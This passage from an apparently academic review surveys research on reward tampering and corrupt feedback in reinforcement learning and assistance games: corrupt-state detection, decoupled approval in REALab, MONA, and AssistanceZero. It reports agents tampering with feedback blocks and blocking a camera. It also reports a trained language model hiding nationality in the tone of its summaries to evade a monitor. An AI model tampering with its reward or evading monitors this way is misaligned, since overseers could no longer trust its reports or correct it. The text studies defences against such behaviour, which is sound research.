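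Mancuso and colleagues tested this in two gridworlds of 25 tiles, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent that learned from the corrupt rewards headed straight for a corrupt corner. It observed an average reward of 73, but its true reward was 48. With corrupt-state detection, the agent earned a true reward of 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes in one world and 2.1 times as many in the other. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these episode figures are noisy. Their proof requires a best route that avoids all corrupt states, but the agent still learned the best policy in the second world, which had no such route.

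The method checks each state against its neighbours, so it works even if the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. This would suit a CIRL robot, whose evidence may not reach far. But the robot would first have to turn the person's choices into rewards on a common scale, and the value she places on states would have to change little between neighbouring ones. The second condition fails if, for example, moving a wheelchair half a metre from the pavement onto the road makes a large difference to her.

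The algorithm can also fail when corrupt states cluster. Suppose five sunlit rooms give the same false reward, three sound rooms give the true one, and all eight are close together. Each sound room conflicts with five others, while each sunlit room conflicts with only three. The algorithm marks the three sound rooms as corrupt, finds no conflicts among the rest, and stops. Mancuso and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case, but the robot cannot tell from the rewards alone whether those assumptions hold.

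Once the algorithm has marked the suspicious states, the smoothness rule gives a highest and a lowest possible reward for each, which together put an upper limit on the robot's regret. Mancuso and colleagues suggest that a robot with access to a supervisor could also ask about the state whose true reward would tighten this limit most. They did not test the idea, but it fits CIRL well because the person can answer questions as part of the game.

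### Asking about an action the agent does not take

In both sets of gridworld experiments, the corrupt states were there from the start. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that can corrupt their feedback by what they do. They use the corrupt feedback MDP, the model introduced with the REALab simulator. At each step, the agent is in a state s and sends the user a query k. The user's true answer is δ(s, k). Meanwhile the agent acts and arrives in a new state s′, where it receives

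c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

The corruption function c depends on s′, so an action can distort the answer that arrives just after it.

In each query, the agent requests a rating of how good an action would be in the current state. This rating, called approval, already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and can ignore later feedback.

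An ordinary approval learner requests feedback on the action it takes. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one and requests feedback on the other.

The simplest example in the paper has two actions. The good action has an approval of 1 and the tampering action has an approval of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next answer. An ordinary approval learner receives 1 when it acts well and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half of the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the answers about either action. The answers then average 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering, so the agent learns to prefer the good action.

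The guarantee covers corruption that adds the same amount to every answer received in a given state:

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

Uesato and colleagues call such corruption additive and query-independent. Their first algorithm uses policy gradients, a method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the feedback on it. With π as the agent's policy and ∇log π(k | s) as the direction that makes the queried action more likely, the average update is

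E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last factor is always 0 because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The corruption therefore doesn't change the average update. E[c_s′] can be separated from the rest only because the agent draws its query and its action independently.

Uesato and colleagues also prove that a decoupled form of Q-learning learns to rank actions as the user does. This version needs a correction because the policy changes during training. When the agent tampers often, it also asks about tampering often, so queries about tampering coincide with inflated answers even though each draw is independent. The correction gives more weight to answers about actions that the agent rarely asks about. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the agent rated the good action higher for over 80 percent of the steps in 98 runs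 with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none with ordinary approval.

They also generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. With decoupling, the policy-gradient agent reached at least 80 percent of the approver's true return in every world, compared with only 35 percent of worlds without it.

### Results in REALab

REALab is a three-dimensional simulator in which the agent's feedback is a number represented by the distance between two blocks. The agent can push or throw these blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

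The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
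| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from rewards it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent shows roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself, since the approval learners tampered when they happened to pass the blocks but did not seek them out. Decoupling then removed about half of the remaining tampering for the Q-learning agent and two thirds for the policy-gradient agent. Decoupling changed the policy-gradient agent's return too little to mean much, because each figure averages only two training runs, whose returns could differ by up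 to 1.

The detector had worked well on earlier agents, but it failed on this one. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

In a second task, where the network that gave approval had learned to avoid tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling may therefore be unnecessary when the user recognises tampering and disapproves of it, but Uesato and colleagues point out that people will often fail to recognise it.

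"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" describes its assumption about corruption as too strong for many real settings, and REALab does not strictly satisfy it. An action might violate the assumption by raising only the feedback about itself, as when a robot persuades its user that persuading her was a good idea. The proofs also assume that the user's approval is accurate, even though she has to judge actions she never sees the agent carry out.

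### Two meanings of "decoupled"

Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the robot receives it in one state but it is about another state. In decoupled approval, the feedback is about the robot's current state, but about a different action from the one it takes. The two methods protect against different errors.

In the sunlit study, the robot always registers the person as wanting to stay. If it asks her there about staying and about leaving, it will register approval of staying and disapproval of leaving, whatever she answers. Because this error always favours staying, it does not cancel out, and decoupled approval doesn't help, though a view from the hall does. If a fault instead added 10 to every rating the robot receives anywhere in the house, every room would be corrupt and the majority-vote theorem would offer no protection. Decoupled approval would still rank the actions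 correctly, because the fault would raise all their ratings equally.

A CIRL robot could use decoupled approval only if the game lets the person answer questions, in which case it could ask her about randomly drawn actions. When it watches her go about her day, she responds to what it has really done, so it has no separate query to draw. A robot with a correct model of her would gain little from decoupling, because it has no motive to inflate her ratings. But if its model omits that one of its actions makes her rate everything more highly, and it asks only about the action it is taking, it will conclude that she likes that action. Asking about independently drawn actions instead would spread the extra approval equally across all of them.

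Uesato and colleagues see an advantage in CIRL because a robot that is uncertain about what people want has reason to keep its feedback reliable. They add that this advantage depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks, whereas decoupled approval works with standard deep reinforcement learning.

### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

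Approval learning reduced tampering in REALab partly because the agents did not plan ahead. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general training method. At each step, the agent maximises the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. It ignores rewards from later steps, so it gains nothing by setting up a trick that would raise only later rewards.

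One test is a gridworld in which the agent can tamper with a sensor. The agent is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each block it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first pushes one block in front of the camera, the episode continues after the other block goes in, and the agent can collect the reward twice. An agent that weights all future rewards equally gains from this if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

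Agents that looked many steps ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed a single block into the hole. The approval it received came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the one-step agent did the task less reliably. Looking a few steps further ahead compensated for the noise, and even when the noise was heavy, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

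The experimenters also tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash on loan applications. The model summarised each application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. It was not supposed to mention the applicant's nationality in the summary, and a monitor penalised it if it did. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and its decisions depended on nationality. Its decisions did not depend on nationality when it was trained with MONA.

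The trick appeared again when Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by how well a frozen copy of a model made decisions using it. The summary writer learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone. They describe this kind of rating as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since it does not depend on what the agent does next. However, it still depends on outcomes that the agent can influence. They conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without using the plan's actual results.

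MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. The robot in the sunlit study can also go wrong in one step. If it misreads the person's approval there, it will follow the false approval at once, even with MONA.

MONA shortens the agent's optimisation horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts when it chooses an action. This is independent of the learning horizon, which is how far evidence about reward reaches. A MONA agent optimises over a single step, but the approval it receives can concern consequences a hundred steps away. A CIRL robot may plan a hundred steps ahead but learn only about the next few rooms from the person's actions. Shortening that robot's optimisation horizon would not extend its evidence, and might reduce it. The robot goes to the hall for a better view because this improves its later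 choices. If it counted only the current step, it would have no reason to go unless the overseer's approval rewarded the trip.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

The CIRL experiments described earlier used a few recipes or a small grid. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The building space holds 1,100 blocks of ten types, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in the earlier work they cite.

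AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating many sequences of moves before each move it makes. AlphaZero is given the rules and the score, but an assistant isn't told the goal or what the person will do next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the goal and the person's actions from the history of the game, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan.

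The first test paired AssistanceZero with a simulated human that imitated recorded players. On its own, the simulated human completed 71 percent of the house with 200 building actions. Together, the pair completed 80 percent, and the human needed 158 actions. AssistanceZero built about 27 percent of the house, while the best assistant trained with PPO built about 7 percent. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* counts AssistanceZero among the methods that work well in practice but have no proof of optimal play.

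Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human, and the two that assumed nearly optimal behaviour predicted real players worst. One of these two approximates Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption in CIRL about how people behave. They trained the final assistant with a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

The other finding is that a single human action can inform the assistant about places the person has not touched. In one game the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one block, the assistant inferred the correct height and removed other blocks. It could do this because it had learned what houses usually look like, and walls usually have an even height. For the same reason, breaking any block in the top row would have revealed the right height. This counts against the expectation that human actions reveal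 little beyond the next few steps, at least where goals have a regular structure. It could also spread an error, because an assistant that misread one action might tear down a whole row of correct blocks.

The assistant in this game sees every block and every human action correctly. Its network also learns to interpret people from simulated games in which nothing is misread, so its training does not teach it to allow for misreadings. AssistanceZero is therefore evidence that larger assistance games can be solved, but not that an assistant can cope with corruption.

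Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language-model assistants in the same way, with messages as actions and a second language model judging whether the assistant completed the task. The judge would be given the task, so the assistant would gain less by fooling the user. But if the judge consistently misjudged certain conversations, its errors would corrupt the training reward.

None of these studies tested a CIRL robot that systematically misreads the person in certain places. The agents in the gridworlds and in REALab received corrupt feedback but did not have to infer a person's preferences from behaviour. The Minecraft assistant did infer preferences, but from actions it saw correctly.

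The Minecraft game would suit such a trial. Experimenters could make the assistant register every block the person breaks in one corner of the site as one she has placed. They could then compare an assistant trained with such misreadings to one trained without them. They could also enlarge the affected corner until her actions elsewhere no longer correct the error.
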